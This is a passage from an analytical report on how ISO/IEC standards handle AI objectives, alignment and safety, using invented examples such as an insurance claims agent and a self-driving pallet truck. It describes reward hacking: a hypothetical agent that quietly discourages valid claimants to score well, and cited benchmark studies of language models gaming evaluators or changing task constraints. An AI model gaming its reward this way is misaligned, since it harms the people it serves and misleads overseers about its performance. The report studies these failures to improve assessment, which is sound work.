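The missing connection matters more for reinforcement learning, which clause 5.11.4 covers. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to gain more of it. The reward is a training objective, and developers hope it represents what they want. A vocabulary for the method therefore needs separate terms for what humans want, what the reward measures and what the system ends up pursuing. If "goal" or "objective" can mean any of the three, "the agent achieved its goal" can describe a system that did what humans wanted or one that pursued something else with disastrous results.

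The definition in ISO/IEC 22989 that refers most directly to what a user means is that of semantic computing, a field that aims to identify the meanings of content and "user intentions" and to express them in a form that machines can process. Identifying intentions is part of alignment, since a system can hardly serve an aim that nobody has conveyed to it. But an assistant could represent a user's intention accurately and still act on a different one.

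*Agentic AI*, from the machine-communication standards body oneM2M, quotes the agent definition to introduce much newer systems that use foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) to break complex problems into steps. The words "its goals" matter more for these agents than for the simpler automated entities the definition also covers, because an agent that chooses its own intermediate steps has more opportunities to take an unwanted direction. The definition doesn't address this risk at any of those steps.

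### Is autonomy the ability to change one's own goal?

Goals appear in ISO/IEC 22989's definition of autonomy. A system is autonomous if it can modify "its intended domain of use or goal" without external intervention, control or oversight, so being able to change its own goal is one of two ways to qualify. This is much stricter than everyday usage. A robot vacuum cleaner that finds its own way round the sofa is *automated*, meaning that it functions without human intervention under specified conditions. To be autonomous, it would have to be able to decide, unsupervised, to do something other than clean the floor, or to clean somewhere its makers never intended.

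The definition shows that the drafters could imagine a machine departing from the goal it was given, but a system's ability to change its goal does not show whether that goal is aligned. The misaligned booking assistant never changed its goal, even when the online page opened. If neither assistant can change its goal unsupervised, neither is autonomous, so the definition does not distinguish between them.

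A system could also become better aligned by changing its own goal. An assistant might start with a badly chosen score, notice that patients in pain are waiting all day, and switch to serving the most urgent first. It would be autonomous under 22989 and better aligned with the owner than before, so being able to change goals is different from having the wrong goal. Most people would still rightly want to know about this ability before installing the system, because the next change might be less welcome.

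Applying the definition at least makes an assessor ask what the system's goal is, since they need to know that to decide whether the system can modify it. Most assessors would probably take the goal from the product documentation, which records what the developer intended, and so would miss a learned goal that differed from the intended one from the start.

ISO/IEC TR 24028, from 2020, has an older definition of autonomy that is in one respect closer to the problem. It defines autonomy as the characteristic of a system "governed by its own rules as the result of self-learning", which emphasizes where the rules came from rather than whether the system can change them. "Serve whoever asks first" is a rule that a system has learned for itself, but so is "serve the greatest need", because the aligned assistant acquired its rule from the same training. The 2020 definition could therefore cover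 both assistants, whereas the 2022 definition probably covers neither.

But a note to the 2020 definition states that autonomous systems are not subject to external control or oversight. The dentist can look at her diary and switch the assistant off, so the older definition, read strictly, excludes both assistants too. The 2020 document itself uses the term more loosely. It defines a robot as having "a degree of autonomy" and notes that a robot includes a control system. In clause 7.1, an "autonomous system" is any system that operates relatively independently.

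These variations can mislead buyers. Suppose a supplier assures the dentist that its assistant "is not autonomous". Under the 2022 vocabulary, this means that the assistant can't change its goal or domain of use unsupervised. The dentist could easily take it as a promise that the assistant has no goal except the one its makers gave it, which is a much stronger claim and, for the misaligned assistant, false. The introduction to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of 42001 includes a related warning that continuously learning systems change their behaviour during use and need special consideration. That would alert a company to a goal that drifts after installation, but not to one that was wrong from the first day and stayed the same.

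### What would the draft amendment add?

The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 22989 may soon gain an official description of alignment, because the draft of Amendment 1, on generative AI, adds two sentences about it to clause 5.18. The first sentence describes AI alignment as an endeavour, but it is circular because it explains alignment as ensuring that certain things "are aligned".

Those things are the "use and outcomes" of AI systems, so ISO/IEC apply the word to how people use a system and what results, without mentioning the system's goals. Like any description based on results so far, this usage distinguishes the two booking assistants only after the online page has opened. A system could also count as aligned while its good outcomes came from luck or from a receptionist correcting its diary every morning.

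Including "use" also changes what counts as alignment. If alignment means a match of aims, a fraudster's system for finding gullible pensioners is aligned with the fraudster. Under the draft, it would be a failure of alignment because its use conflicts with other people's values. Many readers may prefer the draft on this point. But the same term then covers both a tool that does what a criminal wants and a tool that does what nobody wants. These problems need quite different remedies, since better training might fix the second tool but would only make the first serve the criminal better.

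The draft calls for outcomes that match the "values and expectations of humans". Like the definition of trustworthiness, this leaves open whose expectations count, since the healthy planner and the patient in pain are both human. The draft also refers to "human-centric objectives", whereas the definition of an AI system refers to "human-defined" ones. An objective can easily be human-defined without being human-centric, as the fraudster's is.

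The second sentence introduces "safety alignment", a subset of AI alignment that implements safeguards within an AI system and its use. For example, the dentist's supplier might add a rule that keeps two early slots free for emergencies. This would plausibly count as safety alignment, and patients in pain would be better off, but the assistant would still favor the fastest callers for every other slot. Such a safeguard is useful because it limits the harm a wrong goal can do, but it doesn't correct the goal.

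The draft amendment would still leave alignment undefined. It proposes seventeen numbered definitions, including ones for "token", "attention" and "diffusion model" and two for "transformer", but adds nothing to clause 3.5, which holds the terms related to trustworthiness. One new entry is "prompt", the input that gives a generative AI system its overarching instructions. People now convey many of their aims to AI systems in prompts, but the amendment would not define a term for whether a system pursues what they meant.

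The European listing gives 17 March 2027 as the publication date, and the text could change before then. If the current wording is kept, it may reach more readers than most standards do, because ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) resolved in Seoul to support a request to make the amendment freely available.

There is little sign that other work on the vocabulary will produce a better definition. ISO/IEC registered a second part of 22989 in August 2024, but it covers terminology for AI in healthcare. In October 2025, ISO/IEC registered a second amendment to the existing text. The German standards body's listing says it was assigned to the SC 42 working group on foundational standards. The amendment's title doesn't state a subject, so it could still cover agents or alignment.

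## Whose objectives does ISO/IEC 42001 mean?

ISO/IEC 42001 is clearer about objectives than the vocabulary it relies on. In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, clause 3.6 defines an objective as a "result to be achieved". According to its notes, an objective can also be expressed as an "aim", "goal", "target" or "purpose", and AI objectives "are set by the organization" in line with its AI policy. Under clause 3.1, an organisation is a person or a group of people. A trained model is neither, so it can't set an AI objective in this sense.

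An "AI objective" therefore belongs to the organisation rather than the AI system, just as a "road safety objective" belongs to the council. Machine-learning engineers use "objective" to mean the quantity that a learning algorithm optimises in a training run. A claims manager and an engineer could both sign a page headed "AI objectives" while understanding the term differently.

The definition also leaves out the aims of people outside the organisation. A policyholder who wants her insurer to pay for a burst pipe is an "interested party", and what she wants is a need or an expectation, not an objective. Under clause 4.2, the organisation determines which of its interested parties' requirements are relevant and which its management system will address. Clause 6.2 requires it to take applicable requirements into account when it sets AI objectives, so her wishes can influence those objectives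 if the insurer has chosen to address them.

### What must an organisation do with its objectives?

Clause 6.2 requires every organisation that claims conformity to set AI objectives that are consistent with its AI policy and, if practicable, measurable. The organisation must document, communicate and monitor these objectives, and update them when appropriate. It must also plan what it will do to achieve them, what resources it will need, who will be responsible, when the work will be finished and how it will evaluate the results. A company that already runs a quality management system will recognise nearly all of these requirements.

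All these steps concern people. "Communicate" means telling staff, and clause 7.3 also requires staff to know about the AI policy. No step in clause 6.2 covers how an objective gets from the staff into the AI system.

Because the clause says objectives must be "measurable (if practicable)", a company may comply by writing a numerical target for an aim it can count and leaving one it can't count as a sentence in a policy. The numerical target is the easiest for an engineer to turn into a training objective, so the other aim may never be built into the system.

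Four controls in Annex A add detail. An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the exclusion in its "statement of applicability", the document that lists the controls it considers necessary. Clause B.1 lets an organisation ignore any of the guidance in Annex B without explaining why.

| Control | What the organisation documents | Relevant guidance in Annex B |
|---|---|---|
| A.6.1.2 | Objectives for responsible development, which it must also build into the development process | Carry an objective such as fairness through requirements, data, model training and testing |
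| A.6.2.2 | Requirements for a new AI system or a major enhancement | Record why the system is needed "and its goals" |
| A.6.2.3 | The design and development of the system, "based on organizational objectives", requirements and specification criteria | Record choices such as the learning algorithm and how the developers mean to train the model |
| A.9.3 | Objectives for responsible use | Consider objectives such as fairness, reliability and safety, and decide where people should check outputs |

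The guidance on A.6.1.2 goes furthest because it explicitly includes model training. A developer who names fairness as an objective should be able to identify a part of the training process that supports it.

The phrase "and its goals" in the guidance on A.6.2.2 could refer to the goals of the system, the organisation or the project. The examples that follow are a business case, a customer request and government policy, which are people's reasons for building something. Even if "its" refers to the system, the organisation normally writes this record before training, when the system hasn't learned any goals, so the record would describe the goals that the developers hope it will have.

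Annex C lists eleven possible objectives: accountability, AI expertise, availability and quality of data, environmental impact, fairness, maintainability, privacy, robustness, safety, security, and transparency with explainability. A note to clause 6.2 calls them "AI objectives", while the annex itself calls them "organizational objectives", which supports the reading that the two are the same. Most are qualities a company might want in any AI system, and the others are resources or effects. None is about whether a system pursues the purpose the company built it for. Clause C.2.3 comes closest, stating that developers need data to train and verify systems for "the intended behaviour".

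Annex C isn't exhaustive, so a company could add "the system acts on the aims we gave it" as a twelfth objective. The company would have to think of that itself, since even the annex's entry on machine learning as a source of risk (C.3.4) covers data quality and collection but not what the algorithm optimises.

### The objective that an algorithm optimises

ISO and IEC describe the machine-learning sense in a different standard. The introduction to ISO/IEC's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML)* (2022), also known as ISO/IEC 23053, says that developers build machine-learning systems by fitting algorithms to training data or by "maximizing a reward". It also repeats the phrase "human-defined objectives" from the vocabulary standard, but doesn't relate the reward to those objectives. ISO/IEC 42001 refers readers to 23053 for details of machine-learning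 tools. 42001 itself doesn't use the word "reward", and it uses "loss" only for the loss of confidentiality or integrity.

When a model learns from examples with known answers, training amounts to this:

minimise over θ:  E[ L( f(x; θ), y ) ]

Here *x* is an input, such as a claim file, and *y* is the right answer for it, such as "valid". The model is *f*, and *θ* is its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so *f*(*x*; *θ*) is the model's answer. The loss *L* measures how bad that answer is compared with *y*. *E* is the expected value, or average, over all the files the model might receive. Developers can't calculate that average, so they minimise the average loss on their training examples and hope that future files will be similar.

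In reinforcement learning, the developers supply a reward function instead of the right answers. A simple version of the objective is:

maximise over θ:  E[ r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(sₙ, aₙ) ]

The first situation, *s*₁, might be a claimant's opening message, and the first action, *a*₁, a request for a photograph. The reward function *r* assigns a number to each pair of situation and action, and *n* is the number of steps in the case. The parameters *θ* now determine how the model chooses its actions. *E* averages over cases and over any randomness in the model's choices and the claimants' replies.

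Neither formula includes the organisation's own aim, *U*. That aim affects the outcome only through somebody's choice of the data or environment and of *L* or *r*, which are both forms of the training objective, *R*.

Researchers usually call *R* a "proxy" when it stands in for an aim that is hard to measure. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a reward is misspecified whenever it does not rank outputs in the same order as the true objective. A proxy can therefore give different scores from the true objective and still be well specified, as long as better outputs always score higher. "Reward hacking" happens when optimisation makes a model favour outputs that score highly on the proxy but are worse by the true objective.

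### A claims agent that scores well

Suppose a home insurer wants to settle claims fairly and fast, and its AI policy commits it to both. The claims department sets a measurable AI objective of closing at least 80% of claims within ten days, with upheld complaints on no more than 2% of claims. The insurer then trains an agent that deals with claimants by message. The agent can ask for documents, explain the insurance policy, pay a claim or refuse it. During training, it earns one point for each claim closed within ten days and loses five for each upheld complaint.

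A file counts as closed if the agent pays the claim or refuses it. It also counts as closed if the claimant withdraws.

The table uses invented figures to compare two agents that this training might produce. Each handles 1,000 claims, of which 900 are valid. Of the valid claims, 600 are simple and 300 are complicated, such as a leak with no obvious source.

| Result | Fair agent | Discouraging agent |
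|---|---|---|
| Simple valid claims paid within ten days | 600 | 600 |
| Complicated valid claims paid within ten days | 120 | 0 |
| Complicated valid claims paid later | 180 | 60 |
| Valid claims withdrawn | 0 | 240 |
| Invalid claims refused within ten days | 90 | 90 |
| Invalid claims refused later | 10 | 10 |
| **Files closed within ten days** | **810** | **930** |
| **Upheld complaints** | **10** | **15** |
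| **Total reward** | **760** | **855** |

The fair agent earns 810 points for closed files and loses 50 for complaints, while the discouraging agent earns 930 and loses 75. The expected reward per claim is 0.76 for the fair agent and 0.855 for the discouraging one, so an algorithm that maximises expected reward will select the discouraging agent.

It does this politely. When a claim looks complicated, it asks for one more document, then another, and mentions that claims can affect next year's premium. Each message would be defensible on its own. After a week of these messages, 240 people with valid claims have given up.

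The discouraging agent does better than the fair agent on the insurer's documented objective. It closes 93% of files in time, against 81%, and its 1.5% rate of upheld complaints is within the limit. But more than a quarter of the people the insurer ought to pay get nothing. A crude score for the insurer's real aim might give one point for each right decision within ten days and half a point for each later one, and subtract one point for each valid claim withdrawn. The fair agent would then score 905 and the discouraging agent 485. The proxy and the real aim rank the two agents in opposite orders, so the reward is misspecified.

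The insurer included the complaint penalty to represent fairness, and it would work if people who were treated badly tended to complain. The discouraging agent would need at least 35 upheld complaints to fall behind. But someone who has come to believe that her claim is hopeless probably won't complain, so the penalty is weakest in the cases where the insurer needs it.

Human staff with a bonus for closed files might behave the same way. But a human claims handler usually knows what insurance is for, and may feel bound by the word "fairly" in the company's policy. An agent built on a large language model can also read the policy, and could probably explain it better than most of the staff, but its training rewards it for closing files whether or not it follows the policy.

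### Which clause applies at each step?

The insurer's aim takes several forms on its way into the agent, and the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 cover the earlier forms much better than the later ones.

| Form of the aim | In the insurer's case | Relevant parts of 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational objective | Settle claims fairly and fast | Clauses 5.2 and 6.2; controls A.6.1.2 and A.9.3 |
| Specification | Close 80% within ten days, with upheld complaints on at most 2% | Clause 6.2, for the target; control A.6.2.2, for the system's requirements |
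| Training objective | One point per file closed in time, minus five per upheld complaint | Control A.6.2.3 and the guidance on A.6.1.2, neither of which mentions rewards |
| Learned goal | Get files closed, by withdrawal where that is quickest | None directly; A.6.2.4 and A.6.2.6 cover testing and monitoring |

Most of the error in this example occurs before training. The claims department replaces "fairly" with "few upheld complaints" when it writes its target, and the reward then matches that target closely. A reviewer who compared the reward with the target would find them consistent. She would notice the problem only if she went back to the policy and asked what "fairly" meant.

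The specification has a further difficulty. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment working correctly. According to clause 9.2.1, the choice of training data, together with any loss function, replaces a formal specification of how the system should operate. If so, the insurer effectively has two specifications: the requirements in its files, and the reward and cases from which the agent learned. Control A.6.2.2 clearly applies to the requirements in the files.

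Clause 8.4.3.1 of TR 5469 covers reward hacking, in which AI technology "games" its reward function and reaches a solution that is better mathematically but dangerous in the real world. In its example, a camera system earns rewards for detecting people, so it follows the same people and may miss critical events elsewhere. The insurer's agent fits this description fairly well, apart from the physical danger.

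So "reward hacking" is already an ISO/IEC term of sorts, but it doesn't yet appear in the management standard, 42001. TR 5469 is only a Technical Report, and it was published the year after 42001, whose bibliography doesn't include it.

TR 5469 offers two remedies. One is an independent system that checks whether the main system has earned its rewards. The other is a separate reward function, trained in advance, that depends only on the desired outcome. The insurer could use a low-tech version of the first by having experienced staff decide a random sample of withdrawn claims as if the claimants had persisted. Twenty files would probably be enough to reveal the problem, since every withdrawn claim in the example was valid.

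42001 would allow the insurer to do this, and some of the guidance supports it. Under control A.6.2.4, on verification and validation, the organisation can evaluate a system against its objectives for responsible development, which might include fairness. The guidance on A.6.2.6, on operation and monitoring, advises organisations to consider how their metrics depend on each other and how non-AI processes perform. If 3% of claimants used to withdraw when people handled the claims, an insurer following this advice should notice a rate of 24%.

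But someone has to decide to count withdrawals. The same guidance recommends checking that a system "continues to meet its design goals". If the insurer treats its documented target as the design goal, the discouraging agent easily passes that check.

### How often do agents exploit a proxy?

Researchers have studied reward hacking by giving a system two scores, a proxy reward that its training or task uses and a true reward that measures what the researchers want. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) contains a simple case. A model answers multiple-choice questions from a general knowledge test, and some of the questions come with a hint. On those questions, the proxy reward is 1 if the model gives the hinted answer, while the true reward is 1 only if it gives the correct one, so following a wrong hint earns 1 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward. The researchers can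 see this because they have the answer key, but the insurer has no answer key for its 1,000 claims unless it pays people to make one.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested tool-using language models for how often they exploited shortcuts in tasks. Some tried to change a task's constraints, and others aimed at the evaluator's measurements instead of doing the work. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two Claude models also succeeded at 86.2% and 88.5% of the tasks, so a model can evidently do such tasks well without cheating. R1-Zero and OpenAI's o1 tried to change the constraints more often on harder versions of the tasks.

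DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a version of another of its models, DeepSeek-V3. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, reports exploit rates of 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. The survey treats this as suggestive evidence about training in one family of models, and warns against quoting the ratio without the absolute rates. It also recommends that researchers report whether the behaviour persists once they close the loophole.

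Other evidence suggests that more training on a proxy can make things worse. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan, 2026) adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid-based games, into text for language models. The agent can see one reward, while a hidden score measures whether it behaves safely. Even without special training, models often earned a high visible reward but a poor hidden score. Training them directly on the visible reward widened the gap. Çağatan attributes this to the models being competent from the start, which led them to settle on a high-reward strategy before they had discovered a safer one.

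These rates would not transfer to an insurer, because the tasks were artificial and the insurer's shortcut depends on how people behave when they are discouraged. But the experiments show that the gap between a proxy and a true score can be measured, and that some but not all agents exploit it.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect loopholes. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues that a proxy can be unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant, meaning that it gives every outcome the same score. A proxy that ranks all possible strategies exactly as the true reward does must be an exception. Otherwise, some change of strategy will raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, though the proof doesn't show that training will find that strategy.

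The insurer would face this problem if it tried to fix its reward. Raising the penalty for an upheld complaint from five points to 25 would put the fair agent ahead, 560 to 555. But an agent that discouraged only the claimants who seemed least likely to complain could still outscore both.

### Does control A.6.2.3 already close the gap?

A defender of ISO/IEC 42001 could reply that the standard already addresses the insurer's mistake. Under A.6.2.3, the organisation documents a design based on its organisational objectives. The reward is part of the design, and fairness is one of the insurer's objectives. A reward for discouraging valid claims isn't based on fairness, so the insurer has failed to apply the control.

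This is a good argument, especially together with the guidance that fairness should carry through into model training. If the insurer's engineers had followed that guidance and asked which part of the reward represented fairness, they would have found only the complaint penalty. Someone might then have asked about people who don't complain. The control gives a reviewer a legitimate reason to ask that question.

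But "based on" is a weak relation. The insurer can trace the reward point for closing a file to "fast" and the penalty for complaints to "fairly", and documenting both links is enough under the guidance on A.6.2.3. The guidance's list of design choices includes how the developers intend to train the model, which covers the reward, but it doesn't call for an argument that a high reward would mean the organisation was getting what it wanted.

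The control also doesn't specify which organisational objectives count. A companion standard, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance for AI Applications* (2024), gives profit and value for customers as examples of what an AI producer might pursue. If the average valid claim is worth £2,000, the agent that discourages claims saves the insurer £480,000 on every 1,000 claims, which serves profit very well. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't rank an organisation's objectives, so a design could be based on one of them and undermine another. If the insurer secretly wanted fewer payouts, the agent would be working as intended.

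Many insurers would buy such an agent instead of training one. "The organization" in 42001 is whichever company applies the standard, so a supplier that follows A.6.2.3 bases its design on its own objectives, which may include selling software that closes files quickly. The insurer documents its objectives under A.9.3, where the guidance suggests checking whether a third-party product fulfils them. Both companies could follow their controls without anyone comparing the reward with what the insurer meant by "fairly", and the supplier may regard the reward as a trade secret.

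The control is least useful for the learned goal, because it covers how people design and develop a system, and a system can learn a wrong goal from a correct reward. TR 5469 warns in clause 9.3.2 that even with a well-designed data set "there is no guarantee" that training will produce the intended behaviour. A system could fail in this way even with a perfect record under A.6.2.3.

The insurer would still have this problem if it gave an existing language model written instructions instead of a reward. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* treats a user's prompt as a proxy for what the user has in mind. The two differ by the requirements she never stated, the constraints she took for granted and the alternatives she rejected without recording why. An agent can therefore follow the prompt exactly and still do something she didn't want.

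Good documentation can narrow that gap, and 42001 could help more than it does now. For each part of the reward or prompt, the insurer could record in its design record which objective that part represents and how an agent might satisfy it without serving the objective. An honest engineer would have to note, for example, that the "one point for each file closed within ten days" is also earned when the claimant gives up. Control A.6.2.3 allows such entries but doesn't require them.

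## What does it mean to call an AI system safe?

The insurer's paperwork could be complete without showing what its claims agent had learned. Safety is a different check because it depends on what happens to people and things. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and SC 42 copied that definition into TR 24028, its report on trustworthiness. The definition doesn't mention faults, intentions or goals. A system can therefore be unsafe even when it works exactly as its makers built it, and misalignment doesn't make a system unsafe if its unintended goal harms nobody.

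### Harm, hazard and risk

Suppose a builders' merchant uses a self-driving pallet truck to carry bricks around a yard where customers also walk. Guide 51 defines a series of linked terms for what could go wrong.

Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a moving truck loaded with half a tonne of bricks. A customer standing in the truck's path is in a hazardous situation, and if the truck fails to stop, that is a hazardous event. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether they can avoid or limit the harm, for instance by jumping aside.

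Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society". Residual risk is the risk left after the designers and owners have done what they can. So the truck is safe if its residual risk is no higher than society currently accepts for such machines in such places. An unchanged truck could become unsafe if people became less willing to accept accidents. Clause 6.2.2 of the Guide calls for the tolerable level to be reviewed, particularly when new technology makes improvements affordable.

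This works reasonably well for lifts and kettles, where accident records and long use have established what risks people will accept. It is harder to apply to AI systems that do jobs no machine did before. A committee can balance cost, usefulness and "the ideal of absolute safety", as clause 6.2.1 suggests, but it can't rely on a social consensus about acceptable risk, because none has formed yet.

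The Guide also discourages the word "safe" as a label, since buyers may take it as a promise that nothing can go wrong. Clause 4.2 recommends naming the objective instead, so a "safety helmet" becomes a "protective helmet". Following this advice, the truck's supplier would replace "safe truck" with something like "truck that gives way to pedestrians". That label states the truck's intended goal, so it is a better starting point for testing alignment.

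### How stable is the definition?

ISO and IEC have reworded their definition of safety twice. The first edition of Guide 51, from 1990, defined it as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", following an earlier guide to general terms. The second edition, from 1999, shortened this to "freedom from unacceptable risk", which lost no meaning because the definition of risk already referred to harm. The third edition, from 2014, replaced "unacceptable" with "not tolerable", though a note to it treats acceptable and tolerable risk as synonyms. This change mainly made the terms consistent, since the 1999 edition had defined "tolerable risk" but hadn't used the term in its definition of safety.

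The definition of harm changed a little more. It began with "physical injury" in the 1999 edition, and the 2014 edition dropped "physical". The newer wording more clearly covers someone who develops severe anxiety after dealing with a hostile claims agent, though "damage to the health of people" might have covered her before.

A fourth edition doesn't seem to be in progress, since ISO/IEC confirmed the 2014 text on 14 July 2025 and the listing shows no replacement project. IEC's *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system* (2026) is a new supplement on workplaces where people, machines and their surroundings jointly reduce risk.

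Other definitions are still in use. The *safety* entry for control technology in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, keeps the word "unacceptable" and covers only risk "to the outside" from the equipment, so a truck that wrecked only itself would still be safe.

ISO/IEC's general IT vocabulary TS 5723, *Trustworthiness* (2022), has its own definition of safety, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology quotes in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). Under this definition, a safe system does not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. This is stricter than Guide 51 in one way, because it allows no tolerable level of risk. But whoever defines the conditions has a lot of control over what counts as safe. If the supplier defines them as use in a warehouse among trained staff, the truck can meet the definition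 even if it endangers customers in a yard.

ISO/IEC 22989, the AI vocabulary standard, apparently doesn't define safety. Its introduction lists safety among the properties buyers could use to compare AI products, but safety is missing from clause 5.15 and from the standard's entries on SC 42's working page. ISO/IEC 42001 therefore inherits no definition of safety from 22989. A company that applies 42001 may fall back on the everyday sense of "safe" as protected from all hazards, which clause 4.1 of Guide 51 describes as a misunderstanding.

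The phrase "safety alignment" in the draft amendment wouldn't fill this gap, since ISO/IEC explain it only by reference to "safeguards".

### A mismatch inside TR 24028

In TR 24028, ISO/IEC take "harm", "hazard" and "safety" from Guide 51 but take "risk" from ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management. Risk there means the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The entry for safety then contains a cross-reference to the entry for risk, which invites readers to substitute one definition into the other:

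- With Guide 51's definition of risk, safety is freedom from an intolerable combination of the probability and severity of harm.
- With ISO 31000's definition of risk, safety is freedom from an intolerable effect of uncertainty on objectives.

The second version replaces harm with someone's objectives. If the builders' merchant's only objectives are sales and prompt deliveries, an injured customer matters to "safety" only through lost trade or a lawsuit, while a late load of bricks becomes a safety problem. And if the truck were certain to hit exactly one customer every Friday, there would be no uncertainty, so arguably no risk and no safety problem. Under Guide 51, the same collisions would be a very high risk, because the probability of harm is one.

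Engineers probably won't read the report so literally. A note to its definition of risk adds that people usually express risk in terms of events, consequences and likelihood, and the report defines harm and hazard a few pages away. But a vocabulary is mainly useful to people who don't already share an understanding, and this one doesn't specify whose objectives it means. The 1990 wording, "unacceptable risk *of harm*", would have avoided the problem because it keeps harm in the definition whichever meaning of risk one uses.

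The flawed version of the definition comes closer to alignment than the sound one. The insurer wanted to settle claims fairly, and its agent deviated from that objective. If "objectives" in the definition means those the system's owner actually holds, an uncertain departure from them is a "safety" matter even when nobody gets hurt. Nothing in the report suggests that its drafters intended this reading. It would also fail as an account of alignment if the owner had bad objectives, or if the affected people wanted something different.

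The report also uses "harm" more broadly than it defines it. The definition covers injury, ill health, and damage to property or the environment. But clause 5.1 gives harm to people's rights and freedoms, or to a community, as an example of an unintended consequence, clause 7.2 includes intangible harm under safety, and the entry for "threat" refers to harm to organisations. Lost rights and a damaged organisation don't obviously fit the definition.

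ISO/IEC 42001 uses a third definition of risk. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition defines it as "effect of uncertainty", with no mention of objectives, and its notes allow the effect to be positive or negative. A safety engineer who works from Guide 51 and a manager who works from 42001 could therefore keep separate risk registers for the same truck and list different things in them. The 42001 audit covers how the organization treats the risks it finds.

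### Can a learned goal be a hazard?

The manufacturer trained the pallet truck in a closed warehouse. The training objective rewarded prompt deliveries and heavily penalised any contact with a person, which is what the manufacturer wanted. But the warehouse staff always stepped aside when a truck approached. One truck learned to give way to people, while another learned to keep going because people moved out of its way. Neither touched anyone during training, so neither incurred the penalty.

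The second truck has learned the wrong goal, and that goal is a "potential source of harm", which is how Guide 51 defines a hazard. The definition applies whatever the cause, and the source of harm need not be a defect. Boiling water is a hazard even in a kettle that works perfectly. Similarly, an assessor can list "doesn't give way" as a hazard even if the truck sees well, steers accurately and follows its learned rule without error.

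The definition can also distinguish the two trucks before anyone is hurt, because "potential" and "probability" both refer to things that haven't happened yet. If customers are going to walk in the yard, the second truck presents a higher risk on the day it arrives, even though its record is as clean as the other's. This is an advantage over definitions that depend on past behaviour.

Only harmful goals count, though. The table applies the 2014 definition of harm to the truck and to the two earlier examples.

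| System | What it aims at instead | Is the result harm under Guide 51? |
|---|---|---|
| Pallet truck | Keeping going, on the assumption that people move | Yes, if it hits someone |
| Booking assistant | Serving whoever asks first | Yes, if a delay lets an infection spread; a few more hours of pain is arguable |
| Claims agent | Getting files closed, by withdrawal if need be | Mostly no, since withholding money doesn't damage property |

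A claimant who can't afford to repair a leak may end up with a rotten floor, which is damage to property. But few assessors would trace that damage back through so many steps to a polite message. The agent that leaves 240 people without money they are owed could therefore pass as safe. An aligned system can also be unsafe. For example, a truck that perfectly obeys a reckless owner may be aligned with him while endangering everyone else.

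Goals that nobody has noticed raise a further difficulty. According to clause 4.1, "safe" means protected from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm", so the second truck is safe until somebody recognises what it has learned. Under the formal definition in clause 3.14, the truck was never safe, because the risk was intolerable whether or not anyone knew about it. The formal definition should probably prevail, since clause 4 is about how to use the words. In practice, though, an assessor can only reduce the risks she has identified, so her signature on a risk assessment certifies something closer to safety in the clause 4.1 sense.

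### The risk-reduction loop

Clause 6.1 sets out a procedure that an assessor repeats until the risk is tolerable. The clause is guidance for people who write standards, and a drafting committee has to decide whether to assess the hazards itself or leave that to manufacturers. A committee on lifts can list most of the hazards itself, but a committee writing for all of AI will have to leave much of this work to whoever makes or sells the product, because the hazards depend so heavily on the application.

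For the pallet truck, the loop would go roughly as follows.

1. The assessor identifies the users and anyone else the truck affects, including people at greater risk. In the yard these include elderly customers and children, who were absent from the warehouse.
2. She identifies the intended use (carrying pallets) and the reasonably foreseeable misuse (perhaps customers hitching a ride).
3. She identifies each hazard in every stage of the truck's life, from installation to disposal. "Doesn't give way" should appear here, if she thinks of it.
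4. She estimates the risk from each hazard and judges whether it is tolerable, possibly by comparison with similar products.
5. If it isn't, she reduces the risk and goes round again.

The outcome for a misaligned system depends on the third and fourth steps. In the third, neither the truck's appearance nor its specification indicates the hazard. The first step gives a hint, because a careful assessor who noticed that the people in the yard differed from those in the warehouse might ask what the truck had learned about them.

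For the fourth step, suppose the truck meets people 500 times a day. In 2% of those encounters, the person is reading a price list or wearing headphones and doesn't notice it. The second truck keeps going every time, and 5% of the people who haven't noticed fail to jump clear. The Guide gives no formula, but multiplying its three elements of probability is a reasonable approximation:

0.02 (exposure) × 1 (the truck keeps going) × 0.05 (no escape) = 0.001

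That is one collision per 1,000 encounters, or one every two days. For the truck that gives way, the middle number is close to zero. The trucks differ in risk only because of that number, which is the only one of the three that depends on the learned goal. An assessor who relied on the manual and assumed that both trucks give way would be wrong about that number for the other truck by almost the maximum possible amount.

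In the fifth step, the Guide sets an order of priority. Designers should first change the design to remove or reduce the hazard, then add guards and protective devices, and then inform users. Clause 6.3.5 forbids using information as a substitute for design measures and guards, so the merchant can't rely on a sign reading "Keep clear of trucks" alone, even if customers would obey it and the truck's learned rule would then work again. A notice of this sort was enough to satisfy the definition of trustworthiness, because it changed what people expected.

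The Guide puts design first because built-in characteristics are likely to remain effective, while guards can fail and people can ignore instructions. This reasoning fits some design changes to a learning system much better than others. Gearing that limits the truck to a slow walking pace will keep limiting it. Retraining the truck among people who stand still also changes the design, but the merchant can't inspect the result the way it can inspect a gearbox, and may have replaced one unknown rule with another. When a system's goal is uncertain, limits on what it can physically do are probably the more reliable kind of "inherently safe design".

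### Does foreseeable misuse cover the system's own behaviour?

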